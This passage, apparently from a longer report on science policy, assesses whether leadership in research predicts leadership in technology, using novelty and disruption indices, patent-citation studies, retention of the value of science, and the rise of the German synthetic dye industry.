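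Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, found no Western lead in novelty among 26 million papers from 1990 to 2019. Like Lockhart and colleagues, they looked at the mix of journals that papers cite, but they measured only how unusual the mix was at publication. They classed about 39 percent of Chinese papers as novel, compared with 38 percent of American ones. China was further ahead in what they call atypical papers, with about 10.5 percent compared with 8.6 percent. These papers cite mostly conventional combinations of journals and a few unusual ones, and are the most likely to become highly cited.

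Much of China's advantage comes from its choice of subjects. Chemists write more atypical papers than scientists in any other discipline, and China publishes a great deal of chemistry. During the 2010s, the United States produced more atypical papers than the world average in every discipline, while China did so in only a few, mainly materials science and chemistry. The definition of novelty is also loose, covering more than a third of all papers. If Chinese papers are common among the fairly unusual and Western papers among the extremely unusual, as Lockhart and colleagues found, both studies could be right.

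An earlier two-page summary of the same project, by Evans, one of the four researchers on the Lockhart study, measured prescience from topics alone and put China ahead. Evans described the United States as "markedly less focused" on emerging, prescient and disruptive research. The later conclusion that the West launches new trends therefore depends on adding context to the measure.

It is unclear whether context deserves that weight. Shi and Evans found that biomedical papers with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely as a random paper to reach the top 10 percent by citations, while those with the most surprising contents were only twice as likely. But Nobel-winning papers had high content novelty and below-average context novelty. Shi and Evans suggest this is because each discipline awards its own prizes and undervalues work that crosses its borders. Someone who trusts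 prizes more than citations would reach a different view of which country is ahead.

### The disruption index

Lockhart and colleagues also compared countries on an older measure, the disruption index, which is meant to separate papers that replace earlier work from papers that build on it. For a given paper, N₁ later papers cite it but none of its references, N₂ cite both, and N₃ cite only its references. The index is

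D = (N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

With 60, 20 and 20 later papers in the three groups, D is 0.4. A score of 1 means that later authors always cite the paper and never its sources, and a score of −1 means that they always cite both. The American patent for the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that led to a Nobel prize, scores 1.

The disruption index is also backward-looking, because it depends on later citations. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that it measures relative innovation, specifically whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. A paper that opened a new question without displacing an earlier answer could therefore score poorly.

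Other problems affect comparisons over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) links changes in the index to changes in citation habits. If researchers cite more papers, they are more likely to cite a paper and its sources together, which lowers D even if the research is just as original. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) traced the well-known finding that science has become less disruptive to papers that databases wrongly record as having no references. These papers automatically score 1, because N₂ and N₃ are zero, and they are more common in older records. Lockhart and colleagues avoid this error by scoring only papers that have both references and citations.

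The results on disruption are hard to use because they conflict. China is behind the United States and Europe according to the text of the supplement, but has overtaken them according to a figure caption. China's share is reportedly smaller among the most disruptive papers.

Deng and colleagues, who also find that China's home bias is shrinking, use a refined version of the index. They compare a paper with each of its references separately and average the scores, then measure how far later papers displace the paper itself. A paper does best if it displaces earlier work and is not displaced in turn. Chinese papers now displace earlier work as much as Western ones do, but they are still displaced more by later work, though that gap is narrowing. These are national averages, so they do not show who produces the rare breakthroughs.

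### The missing link to technology

Lockhart and colleagues do not compare either of their measures with later technology. Related studies suggest that novel science feeds invention. Veugelers and Wang (2019), in *Scientific novelty and technological impact*, matched more than 600,000 papers published in 2001 with later patents. The most novel 1 percent, judged by the combinations of journals they cited, were more likely than comparable papers to be cited in a patent. They also influenced areas of technology that had not drawn on their discipline before. This supports the idea that the Western strength in context prescience has technological value.

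Shi and Evans found weaker support when they ran their model on 6.5 million American patents. The most surprising patents were twice as likely as a random patent to become highly cited, but context predicted citations less well than it had for scientific papers. They think this is because inventors search widely and patent examiners do not enforce the boundaries between disciplines. Combining distant fields may therefore make a scientific paper more useful to inventors but add less to the importance of a patent.

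The two-year window is short for forecasting technology. Veugelers and Wang cite an average gap of 6.67 years between a paper and a patent that cites it directly, and 3 to 4 years in nanotechnology. Lockhart and colleagues chose two years to describe the current state of leadership, and they acknowledge that their scores only identify papers that were two years ahead of their time. A combination that other scientists ignored for five years and then adopted would not count as prescient.

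The lag also limits what anyone can test now. If China took the lead in emergence around 2016, the average patent that drew on that work would date from 2022 or 2023, and products would come later. As with ASPI's counts, a test would have to use the earlier American lead, for example by checking whether shares of emerging and prescient papers in about 2005 predict later patents or production better than shares of highly cited papers do. Evans listed extending the work to patents and products among the project's next steps.

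## How much of a country's research turns into technology at home?

A country's research can lead to inventions abroad rather than at home. Inventors in the United States keep nearly 70 percent of the commercial value from American science. In most other countries, domestic inventors keep less than 20 percent of the value from their own country's science. Two countries with the same research record can therefore end up with very different amounts of technology.

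The gene-editing method CRISPR drew on research from several countries before it was patented, according to *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026). American researchers did the early work of cataloguing genomes. Scientists in Spain, France and the Netherlands then developed many of the concepts, using their knowledge of salt-loving bacteria and yogurt cultures. Researchers and investors around San Francisco and Boston turned the result into patents.

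### How research reaches companies

Published findings are the easiest part of research to use from abroad. A chemist in Seoul can read a paper from Boston on the day it appears, so publication alone gives the country that funded the work little advantage. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) cites surveys and historical work suggesting that companies gain more from open science, which gives them project ideas and saves them wasted effort, than from the inventions that universities patent and license.

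The other channels work better close to home. Universities train graduates, many of whom take jobs in the same country. Laboratories develop instruments and methods, and a nearby company can send someone to learn them. Scientists start companies, often near the university where they still have colleagues. Companies also pay laboratories to work on particular problems, and this research may never appear in a journal.

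*From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2022) examines a French programme that gave several billion euros to clusters of academic laboratories. It measures each company's exposure to the funding by how close the company's science was to that of the funded groups. The most exposed quarter of companies raised their research and development (R&D) effort by 20 percent compared with the least exposed quarter. In this study, the gains came mainly through contracts between companies and public laboratories, and less through staff moves and informal contact. That favours companies within easy reach of the laboratories, but the comparison doesn't show how much companies in other countries gained.

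Tacit knowledge is one reason distance matters. A paper on growing a crystal can give the temperature and the ingredients, but the person who grew it also knows what the melt looks like just before it goes wrong. To learn this, a company has to hire that person or work alongside them. Some of the benefit of research therefore stays where the researchers are, and moves when they do. Esposito argues that visa limits on scientists' travel are especially risky for the spread of knowledge because so much of it passes face to face.

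In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects, which is why firms that do their own research make better use of other people's. A country with excellent universities may therefore get very little from its discoveries if it has no companies working in the same field, and a country with strong companies can profit from science done abroad.

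### Following research through patents

A patent's front page lists earlier work that bears on the invention, often including scientific papers. Researchers can match these references to databases of papers to see who funded the science, where its authors worked and where the inventors lived. Azoulay and colleagues prefer references to papers over references to other patents, because patent examiners add many of the references to patents.

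Most science reaches patents indirectly. Esposito started from papers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and looked for the shortest chain of citations linking each to a patent. In the median chain, a patent cited a paper, which cited a second paper, which cited the NSF-funded one. For chains of that length, the average time from the NSF-funded paper to the patent application was eight years. Counting only direct citations misses many of these links.

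Even long chains of citations miss much of the influence of research on technology. An engineer may use skills learned in a laboratory and cite none of its papers. Companies keep some inventions secret, and an inventor can use an idea without naming its source. Azoulay and colleagues studied 315,982 life-science patents granted by the US patent office between 1980 and 2012. Of these, 44 percent cited research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but 84 percent cited research on topics similar to what the NIH had funded. Similarity doesn't prove influence, so the share influenced by NIH research probably lies between the two figures. Citations can also overstate influence, since a patent lawyer may cite a paper the inventor never read to mark the limits of a claim.

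### Do the grants cause the patents?

A chain of citations cannot show that an invention would not have happened anyway, because governments and companies often pursue the same promising research. For example, both may have put more money into research on cell signaling after the cancer drug Gleevec succeeded. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by finding research areas that received extra money more or less by chance.

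The NIH makes its grants in two stages. Around 180 committees, each covering a scientific topic, score the applications. Each application then goes into the queue of one of the NIH's institutes, most of which cover a disease or part of the body. The institute funds its queue in order until the money runs out. Because the order depends on how an application ranked within its own committee, an institute can fund one application and not an equally good one from a different committee.

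Azoulay and colleagues studied the 25 applications just above and the 25 just below each funding cutoff. If luck alone decided, about half of any research area's applications in that window would get funding. If six applications on tumour physiology fall in the window and four get funding, the area has one more grant than the expected three, worth about $1.6 million on average. The researchers compared later patenting in areas with large and small windfalls, after adjusting for the reviewers' scores.

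One study found that an extra $10 million of NIH money led to 2.7 more patents by companies, or about one for every two or three grants. This net figure allows for projects that companies may have dropped because the government was already paying for the work. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so a forecaster who looks only within one field will miss much of the effect. The scientists' own patents made up only a small part of the increase.

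This is strong evidence that research causes invention, at least in medicine, where companies rely heavily on published science and patent most of what they find. But even twenty years after a grant, the chance that it had contributed to a patent on an approved drug was below 5 percent. The study also doesn't measure national advantage, because Azoulay and colleagues counted patents by foreign companies along with American ones. A Swiss drug company's patent based on NIH research adds as much to the 2.7 figure as an American company's would.

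### Science Rank and the share that stays at home

*Spillovers from science* (Martin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure called Science Rank to trace where the value of research goes. It combines citations between patents and papers with citations among papers, then passes part of each patent's private value (what it is worth to its owner) back along these links to the science behind it.

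In a simplified example, a patent worth $10 million cites one paper, which cites one earlier paper. If half the value passes back at each step, the first paper gets $5 million of credit and the earlier one gets $2.5 million. Counting only direct patent citations would give the earlier paper no credit. The total credit for a country's papers measures the value of its science to inventors everywhere. The country's retention rate is the share of that credit that comes from patents by its own inventors.

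Martin and colleagues checked the measure against scientific awards and found that it was much better than direct citation counts at picking out influential work. This supports the ranking of papers, but it is a weaker test of how the value is divided between countries, because that division also depends on where inventors patent and whom they cite.

*Spillovers from Science* (Martin, 2026), a short summary, reports that American science generates the most value in total and the second most per paper, after Switzerland's. It also reports that the United States retains nearly 70 percent of the value of its science, South Korea 30 percent and most other countries less than 20 percent.

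The amount that a country keeps is

value kept at home = value of its research × retention rate

Suppose country A's research is worth 200 and it retains 20 percent, while country B's research is worth 100 and it retains 70 percent. A keeps 40 and B keeps 70. A would need research worth 350, three and a half times as much as B's, to keep as much as B. If A and B were the only countries, the 160 that A did not keep would go to inventors in B, and the 30 that B did not keep would go to inventors in A. B would finish with 230 and A with 70, although A did two thirds of the research.

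Size explains some of the American figure, just as it explains some of a country's home citations. If nationality made no difference, a small country whose inventors held 2 percent of the world's patent value would retain only 2 percent of the value of its science, so one that retains 15 percent may be doing well for its size. Adjusting for size helps in judging a country's universities, but the unadjusted rate is the right one for forecasting how much technology the country will have.

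### Why South Korea keeps more

Martin doesn't explain South Korea's 30 percent, but absorptive capacity is a plausible reason. South Korea spent 5.2 percent of its GDP on R&D in 2022, compared with 3.6 percent in the United States, according to World Bank figures quoted by Clarivate. Companies do most of South Korea's R&D, and large manufacturers of electronics, cars and chemicals account for much of it. When Korean researchers make a discovery in materials or electronics, there is a good chance that a company at home will understand it and have a use for it.

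R&D spending cannot be the whole explanation, because Israel spends even more, about 6 percent of GDP, and Martin doesn't single it out. Esposito's figures show that Israel is unusually good at using research from abroad. Of ten countries and regions outside the United States, it was the only one that took in more of the science that leads to patents than it passed on. High R&D spending may help a country absorb foreign ideas, but absorbing them does not raise its retention rate, which covers only its own science.

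The rate also depends on which subjects a country's scientists study. If Korean researchers concentrate on the subjects that Korean companies work in, their results will have more users at home than those of a country whose scientists study fields where it has no industry. Nobody has separated these explanations for South Korea, and it would be hard to do so with only one outlier.

### How much American invention relies on foreign science

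Esposito's study shows that the United States relies on foreign science despite its high retention rate. He followed 360,419 NSF-funded papers to the patents at the end of their chains, counting only inventions whose owners had sought patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. American teams wrote 83 percent of the initial papers, as expected given their American funding, and American inventors produced 61.5 percent of the patents. Scientists in other countries wrote 56 percent of the papers in between. Even on the chains that ended with an American inventor, about 45 percent of the papers in between were foreign.

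Esposito then simulated what would happen if knowledge moved less freely across the American border. He deleted a share of the citations that crossed it and, where possible, reconnected each broken chain to a patent by the next shortest route.

| Citations across the US border deleted | Chains ending in American patents | Chains ending in foreign patents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | −11 percent | −7 percent |
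| 100 percent | −16 percent | −64 percent |

Partial barriers hurt the United States more than other countries, because chains that end there cross the border more often. Total isolation would hurt other countries far more than the United States, because they would lose American science altogether. Even so, the number of American patents reached per American paper in the chain would fall by half, and by more than half in AI, quantum science and energy. Part of that drop comes from the measure itself, because Americans would then have to write every paper in the chain.

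The simulation probably overstates some losses. Scientists who could not use a foreign result might find it themselves, but the simulation cannot account for this because it only reroutes existing citations. On the other hand, Esposito starts from NSF-funded work and so leaves out American inventions that began with foreign science. His figures may therefore understate how much science the country imports.

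### When Americans overlook Chinese research

Companies can only use foreign research that they know about. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2022), in *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, tested whether American researchers make full use of Chinese chemistry, a field in which China has long been strong. They matched 6,905 articles from teams led in China with 9,287 from teams led in other countries, all by the most productive chemists outside the United States. The matched articles appeared in the same journal and year, and had similar numbers of authors, lead scientists at a similar career stage, and similar numbers of citations from outside the United States, corrected for home bias. For each article, the researchers listed later American papers on closely related topics that could reasonably have cited it.

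American papers were 28 percent less likely to cite the Chinese work. The chance that any one of these papers would cite a given article was about 3.2 percent, which falls to roughly 2.3 percent for a Chinese article. The gap showed no sign of closing between 2000 and 2018, and no other leading chemistry nation tested had a similar one.

Prejudice against Chinese scientists is unlikely to explain the discount, because there was none for chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China. The discount was about half as large for chemists in China who had trained in the United States. Qiu and colleagues think that American scientists are less aware of work done in China, though they cannot rule out distrust of Chinese institutions. If lack of awareness is the cause, the personal contacts that carry tacit knowledge also help published papers find readers.

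The gap also appears in industry. In most of the comparisons, patents by American inventors cited the Chinese articles 30 to 42 percent less often than the matched articles. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had no list of patents on related topics that might have cited each article, and because the result was only marginally significant in the strictest comparison.

If foreign inventors overlooked useful Chinese research, China's retention rate would rise, but Chinese companies would gain nothing extra. For example, if Chinese research led to 20 units of value at home and 80 abroad, and foreign inventors then overlooked half of what they might have used, China's rate would rise from 20 to 33 percent, but it would still keep only 20 units. It would gain only relative to its rivals, which would have 40 units less.

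### How far a research lead is a national asset

Patents measure who invents, but a country can also benefit from inventions made elsewhere. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States captures about half of the productivity gains from its non-defence public R&D. The foreign gains are concentrated in economies outside the OECD, and the researchers think much of them spread through open science and trade in equipment. This rough figure is lower than Martin's 70 percent, as one would expect if foreigners use American inventions as well as making their own.

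So a research lead is worth a good deal to the United States, and probably much less to an equally strong scientific country with few companies able to use the results. For most countries, most of the commercial value of their research goes abroad. *Efficient industrial policy for innovation* (2021), an earlier paper on patented inventions, concluded that governments, especially those of smaller countries, should coordinate their support for research.

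A country has good reason to keep doing research even when other countries gain much of the value, because it needs its own scientists to use what others discover. Martin finds that many universities in developing countries produce little of value to the world as a whole but a relatively large amount for inventors in developing countries. These universities are far from leading their fields, but they offer local companies research that suits them and people who can explain it. A ranking by highly cited papers measures neither of these benefits.

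## Do countries that lead in research later lead in patents and exports?

Across countries, patents predict later exports better than scientific papers do. China's rise also does not fit well with the usual forecast that a lead in research comes before a lead in exports. Shelton, Fadel and Foland, in *Causal Connections between Scientometric Indicators*, date China's lead in high-technology exports to 2005. At that time the United States still led in highly cited papers in almost every technology that ASPI tracks.

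The export figures overstated China's position, because its factories assembled many goods from parts made in Japan, the United States and elsewhere. Measured by value added, which excludes the imported parts, China took the lead later, sometime after 2012. By 2024 it accounted for 31 percent of the world's research-intensive manufacturing and the United States for 21 percent, according to the National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026), part of its Science and Engineering Indicators reports to Congress. China also took the lead in research between 2012 and 2024, so its history alone can't show whether either lead helped produce the other. Researchers have therefore compared many countries, though none of their studies meets every requirement of a fair test.

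### Comparative advantage in science, patents and exports

In *Unfolding the innovation system for the development of countries*, Pugliese and colleagues asked whether a country's specialisations in science, technology or exports predict its later specialisations in the others. They used citations to each country's papers in about 300 scientific fields, its patents in about 600 kinds of technology, and the value of its exports of about 1,000 products.

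They define specialisation as comparative advantage:

comparative advantage = activity's share of the country's total / activity's share of the world's total

If a country earns 6 percent of its citations in materials science and the world earns 4 percent there, the country scores 1.5. Any score of 1 or more counts as a specialisation.

The next step is to link activities. For a science in one year and a technology in a later year, the researchers calculate

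B = Σ (S / N) × (T / D)

The sum runs over all countries. S is 1 if a country specialises in the science in the earlier year and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of countries for which S is 1. T is 1 if the country specialises in the technology in the later year and 0 otherwise, and D is the number of technologies in which it specialises that year. B is the probability of choosing the technology in question if we pick a random country that specialises in the science, then pick one of its later technologies at random.

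Suppose countries X and Y specialise in a science. Later, X and Z specialise in a certain technology, and X also specialises in one other. The chance of randomly picking X from the two countries that specialised in the science is 1/2, and the chance of then picking the technology it shares with Z from X's two is also 1/2, so B is 0.25. Y and Z add nothing because neither specialises in both the science and the technology.

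A value of 0.25 has to be compared with what chance would produce. If all three countries specialised in two technologies each, and two of the three held this one at random, the expected value would be 2/3 × 1/2, or 0.33, so the science in the example would not help forecast the technology. Pugliese and colleagues make this comparison by shuffling the data many times. Each shuffle keeps roughly the same number of specialisations per country and the same number of countries per activity, but changes which country specialises in what. They count a link as real if B is higher than in 99 percent of the shuffled versions. Unrelated activities would pass this test about 1 percent of the time, so they look for pass rates well above that.

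Technology was the best predictor of both later science and later exports, and the signal was strongest about 20 years ahead. Scientific specialisation was the least useful predictor and gave no information about a country's later technologies. For example, the researchers compared countries' exports of desktop computers in 2006–2010 with their papers and patents in 2004–2008. The exports were clearly linked to patents in computing, but their links to scientific fields were harder to tell from noise.

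### Why science did so badly in this test

Pugliese and colleagues suggest that papers are a poor predictor because anyone can use them, which fits the low retention rates of most countries. Scientific advances that come from new technology are more likely to stay local. For example, researchers discovered superconductors after cooling equipment improved, and those with the best equipment had the best chance of doing so. Some science also has uses so broad that the method cannot detect them. Scientists at the particle physics laboratory CERN invented the World Wide Web, but looking for a link between physics and a particular technology would not reveal this.

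The researchers say that their results do not mean science has no effect on technology. The data also make any delayed effect of science harder to detect than one of patents. Citation records run only from 1996 to 2013 and export records from 1995 to 2014, so the longest possible gap between a paper and an export is 18 years, which is too short to detect a 20-year peak for science. Patent records go back to the nineteenth century. The 20-year peak for patents is also limited by the data, because it relies on patents from about 1975 to 1994, long before China became a major source of them.

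The study also measures specialisation rather than leadership. Suppose a country receives 30 percent of the world's citations and 25 percent of those in chemistry. It may well lead the world in chemistry, but its comparative advantage in the field is 25/30, or 0.83, so it counts as unspecialised. A tiny country that publishes mostly on fisheries would count as specialised in fisheries. ASPI's forecast concerns total output, so these results are only indirect evidence against it.

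Patents could predict later exports partly because countries tend to stay in the same industries. A country that made cars and patented car parts in 1990 was probably still doing both in 2010. Pugliese and colleagues do not check whether adding patents improves a prediction based on a country's earlier exports.

### Scientific strength and scientific specialisation

In *The fruits of intellectual production*, Laursen and Salter (2005) separated a country's specialisation in a science from its strength in it. They studied 17 manufacturing industries in 17 rich countries between 1981 and 1994. To decide which sciences mattered to each industry, they looked at which fields British companies published in. Chemical companies published in 75 of 77 scientific fields, and even carmakers published in 19.

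For each industry, they then estimated how strongly a country's specialisation in production was associated with two features of its science, controlling for its patents and labour costs. The first was its specialisation in the relevant fields relative to its other science. The second was its strength in those fields, measured as its share of the world's papers in them divided by its population.

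Scientific specialisation was a poor guide to specialisation in production, with a positive link in six industries and a negative one in five. Scientific strength per head was a better guide, with a positive link in seven industries, including chemicals, computers, aerospace and scientific instruments. Laursen and Salter suggest that countries with weak science sometimes concentrate on the fields that industry needs, but that this is not enough to compete with countries whose science is strong in absolute terms. If so, Pugliese and colleagues used a measure that was likely to make science look like a weak predictor.

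Patents were again linked to production in more industries than scientific strength was, with a clear link in 14 of the 17. In pharmaceuticals, the link between scientific strength and production was not significant when Laursen and Salter included patents, but it became strong when they left them out. This would make sense if science helped drug companies mainly by giving them something to patent, though a large drug industry could also produce both the papers and the patents.

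Laursen and Salter conclude that countries need their own scientific base to specialise in science-based industries, partly so that they can use knowledge produced elsewhere (absorptive capacity). This supports spending on research but not forecasts based on total paper counts. China publishes about two and a half times as many papers as the United States but has about four times as many people, so it would rank lower per head. Because the study compares science and production in the same years, it can't show which came first, and Laursen and Salter say that 14 years of data are too few to find out.

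### Do papers improve a forecast?

Shelton and colleagues used a test that deals with the problem of persistence. The economist Clive Granger proposed that one series of figures is useful for predicting another only if it improves on a forecast from the second series' own past. To test whether papers (x) predict high-technology manufacturing (y), one fits

yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖyₜ₋ₖ + b₁xₜ₋₁ + … + bₖxₜ₋ₖ + error

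The a terms use past manufacturing and the b terms use past papers. If the b terms significantly improve the forecast, statisticians say that papers "Granger-cause" manufacturing. Despite the name, this shows only that papers are a leading indicator of manufacturing.

When countries are compared at a single date, papers predict high-technology manufacturing about as well as patents do. Among about 40 countries in 2009, papers accounted for 71 percent of the variation in this manufacturing, patents filed in the United States, Europe and Japan for 70 percent, and GDP alone for 57 percent. But when Shelton and colleagues followed countries over time, patents improved forecasts of this manufacturing in 10 of the 29 countries with usable data and in the European Union as a whole, while papers did so in only a couple of countries.

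The researchers used a 10% significance threshold, so about three of the 29 countries should pass by chance even if patents had no predictive value. Ten passed, well above that number, whereas a couple would be consistent with chance. But the United States, China and Japan were not among the ten.

At a single date, manufacturing was most strongly linked to business research spending, which accounted for about 84 percent of its variation. Business research rose before manufacturing in South Korea, Hungary and Romania, but manufacturing came first in China, Germany, Canada and Russia, as it would if companies paid for research out of sales. In China's case, this order matches the early date of its export lead. Shelton and colleagues say that several Asian countries built their export industries on imported technology and invested in their own innovation once they were prosperous.

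The negative result for papers in this test is weaker evidence than the positive result for patents. The series cover only about 14 years, and the Granger test often misses real effects in short series. Most of the reported results for patents cover a lag of just one year, which is far too short to detect an effect of science, given the eight-year lag Esposito found.

### Why Japan's papers look weak

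Countries whose papers are cited heavily for their number by other papers generally also produce science that inventors use, as measured by citations in patents. Patelli, Cimini and colleagues (2017) found this in *The scientific influence of nations on global scientific and technological development*, a study of 33 million papers from 45 countries. They divided each country's share of the world's citations by its share of the world's papers, once for citations in other papers and once for citations in patents. The United States, Switzerland and Singapore scored highest for citations in patents.

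These scores measure influence on inventors anywhere, not how much of the value a country keeps. The data leave out patents from China's patent office, which lowers China's score if Chinese inventors file at home and cite Chinese research. Scores for recent papers are incomplete because papers take about 10 to 15 years to collect most of their citations from patents.

Japan is the clearest case of a country whose citations understate its technological strength. In the physical sciences and engineering, Japanese universities ranked third in the world by number of papers in 2006–2009. According to Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito, they ranked fifth by number of papers in the most-cited 10 percent, and eleventh by estimated number in the most-cited 0.1 percent. Yet Japan had 18 Nobel laureates between 2000 and 2020, in addition to its lead in patents.

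To show how papers on small product improvements could produce this gap, they imagine a country that publishes 15,000 papers a year in a field with a yearly prize for the best paper. Of these, 10,000 report small improvements to devices, and 1.5 percent of those reach the top 10 percent by citations. The other 5,000 are ordinary science, and 12 percent of those reach the top 10 percent. Overall, 5 percent of the country's papers do, which is half the world average. A standard formula for estimating rare successes from this rate predicts one prize every 26 years. Applied to the 5,000 ordinary science papers alone, the formula predicts about one every two years.

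Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito include among their real examples a 2001 paper on an implantable power supply with a rechargeable lithium battery, the kind of paper that patents cite but other scientists seldom do. They have not separated Japan's papers into the two groups, so their explanation remains a conjecture. Even if it is wrong, a forecaster who counted only highly cited papers would have underrated Japan.

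### China's universities as inventors

Lerner, Narain and colleagues (2026) provide the best new evidence that China's research is turning into inventions. For *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, they collected almost 14 million domestic Chinese patent publications and identified those in technologies that the US Defense Department calls critical, such as hypersonics, AI, biotechnology and advanced computing.

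*Sputnik Moments* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers chose the patents. They started with American patents that had Defense Department funding and noted the patent classes and distinctive phrases that went with each technology. They counted a Chinese or American patent as critical only if it belonged to one of those classes and used at least one of those phrases.

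Universities filed 27 percent of the Chinese patents in these technologies, compared with 3.3 percent in the United States, according to *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* (Ostertag 2026), a short ITIF commentary on the study. Private companies filed more than half of the Chinese patents, while state-owned companies and the government filed only 4 percent. Fewer than one in ten of the Chinese patents involved an inventor with American training or experience, so returning scientists cannot account for most of the growth.

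Universities may matter as much to invention in the United States as in China, despite the low American figure. American academics wrote about 29 percent of the scientific articles cited in US patents in 2024, according to the National Science Board. American companies usually do the patenting, while universities supply papers and graduates. In China, the university that publishes the paper is much more likely to file the patent as well.

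Lerner and colleagues also compared patenting with top scientific articles in each technology and year. Articles accounted for 48 percent of the variation in patenting in China and 15 percent in the United States. This is close to a direct test of whether China's patents grow where its science does, but it doesn't show that the science came first. Papers and patents have both risen steeply in China, which would create some correlation by itself, and professors who publish and patent the same result would create more.

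### Are the patents any good?

A common objection is that Chinese scientists and companies file patents to meet official targets or collect rewards. Ostertag cites the 4 percent share of state-owned companies and government as evidence against this, but that figure leaves out universities, most of which are run by the state.

Lerner and colleagues answer the objection better by analysing the wording of the patents. One of their four measures counts patents containing phrases associated with disruptive new technologies. The share of Chinese critical-technology patents with such phrases rose from under 2 percent in the early 1990s to 16 percent in 2022, close to the American share of about 20 percent, according to the Fortune article *Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus* (Osmonbekov 2026). Other measures score a patent highly if its text differs from earlier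 patents and resembles later ones. None of the four measures shows that the quality of Chinese patents fell relative to American patents as their number grew.

Text measures avoid the home bias in citations but have other problems. An applicant can copy fashionable phrases without inventing anything, and a patent whose wording resembles that of later patents may have influenced them or may only have been part of the same trend. Neither text nor citation measures show whether anyone made or sold the invention.

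The National Science Board instead uses citations, calculating the share of each country's patent families (groups of patents that protect the same invention) that are among the world's top 1 percent by citations in later patents. In 2024 Chinese inventors received the most patent families in AI, biotechnology, semiconductors and quantum technology, but American patents are more often highly cited.

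| Field | China's share of the world's patent families, 2024 | Share of American patent families in the top 1 percent, 2010 | Same share, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 75 percent | 2.74 percent | 1.73 percent |
| Biotechnology, including medical technology | 64 percent | 2.6 percent | 3.07 percent |
| Quantum technology | 57 percent | 2.88 percent | 1.84 percent |
| Semiconductors | about 48 percent | not stated | lower than in 2010 |

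Chinese patenting has risen very fast. In 2010, China had only 19 percent of biotechnology patent families and 11 percent of quantum families. American patents have kept their advantage in biotechnology, where 1.18 percent of Chinese families reached the top 1 percent in 2021, but their advantage has shrunk in AI and quantum technology.

As with papers, a country can have a higher rate of highly cited patents than another country but fewer of them in total. American inventors received about 800 quantum patent families in 2024. If 1.84 percent of those become highly cited, that is about 15. China received 4,300, so it would match the United States with a rate of only 0.34 percent, about a third of the world average. China could therefore own more of the best quantum patents despite the American lead in quality.

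### What patents leave out

Most of the Chinese patents protect inventions only in China. The National Science Board counts a patent family if any patent office has granted it, so an invention patented only in China counts as much as one patented around the world. Companies usually pay for foreign patents when they expect to sell abroad or want to stop competitors there. Chinese inventors received 4.6 percent of the biotechnology patents that the US patent office granted in 2024, and 8 percent of the quantum patents, up from about 1 percent in 2010. Trade restrictions may partly explain these low shares, and American inventors file more at home, but the shares still suggest that the 64 and 57 percent figures overstate China's position in world markets.

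Patents also don't always lead to products. Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Osmonbekov that companies put few Chinese university patents to commercial use. Wang expects China to narrow the gap in patent measures but not in overall technological leadership. However, SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, reports that private Chinese companies cite AI patents from universities and state-owned companies slightly more often than they cite one another's. This suggests that those patents have some value, though citing a patent takes much less effort than building a product.

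China's research strength is leading to inventions, at least in the sense that its universities now produce many respectable patents in the same technologies where they publish. Evidence from earlier decades suggests it could take another ten or twenty years to find out whether those patents lead to products that other countries buy.

Weapons research raises the further problem of secrecy. Lerner and colleagues checked patents that the Chinese and American governments had kept secret and later released. In each country, 90 percent of these patents had an inventor who had also filed an open patent. An open patent on a similar invention existed for 89 percent of the Chinese patents and 74 percent of the American ones. Open patents therefore give a fair picture of the secret work that governments have chosen to release, but they don't show work that is still classified or inventions that companies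 keep secret.

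## Have countries led in one and not the other?

Countries have led in research without leading in technology, and the reverse. The United States was the world's largest manufacturer before 1914, while Europe led in science. The Soviet Union had one of the world's largest scientific workforces, but its factories fell behind. Historians know how these cases turned out, but nobody yet knows how China's research lead will. Research and industry have also risen together, as in the German dye industry.

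### Synthetic dyes, 1856–1914

William Henry Perkin, an 18-year-old student at the Royal College of Chemistry in London, made the first synthetic dye by accident in 1856 while trying to make quinine, a malaria medicine. He left the college against the advice of his professor, the German chemist August Wilhelm Hofmann, and opened a factory the next year. For five years British and French firms introduced all the new dyes. Hofmann predicted in 1863 that Britain would soon be the greatest colour-producing country in the world.

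Germany took the synthetic dye market instead. German firms had about half of the world market by 1870 and about 85 percent by 1914, when Britain had 3.1 percent, the United States 1.9 and France 1.2, according to Murmann's *The coevolution of industries and national institutions* (2002). Murmann's *Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* gives other estimates of the German share before the war, from 75 to 90 percent. German chemists found a way to manufacture indigo, which went into production in 1897. World output of natural indigo fell from 19,000 tonnes in 1900 to 1,000 in 1914, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Old King Coal Part 4*, and Britain lost the profits from its Indian plantations.

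Cheap materials and a large home market cannot explain Germany's success in dyes. Britain mined about six times as much coal as Germany in 1859, and German firms imported much of their coal tar, the raw material for the dyes, from British gasworks. Britain also had 23 times Germany's cotton-spinning capacity in 1852, so it had far more cloth to dye.

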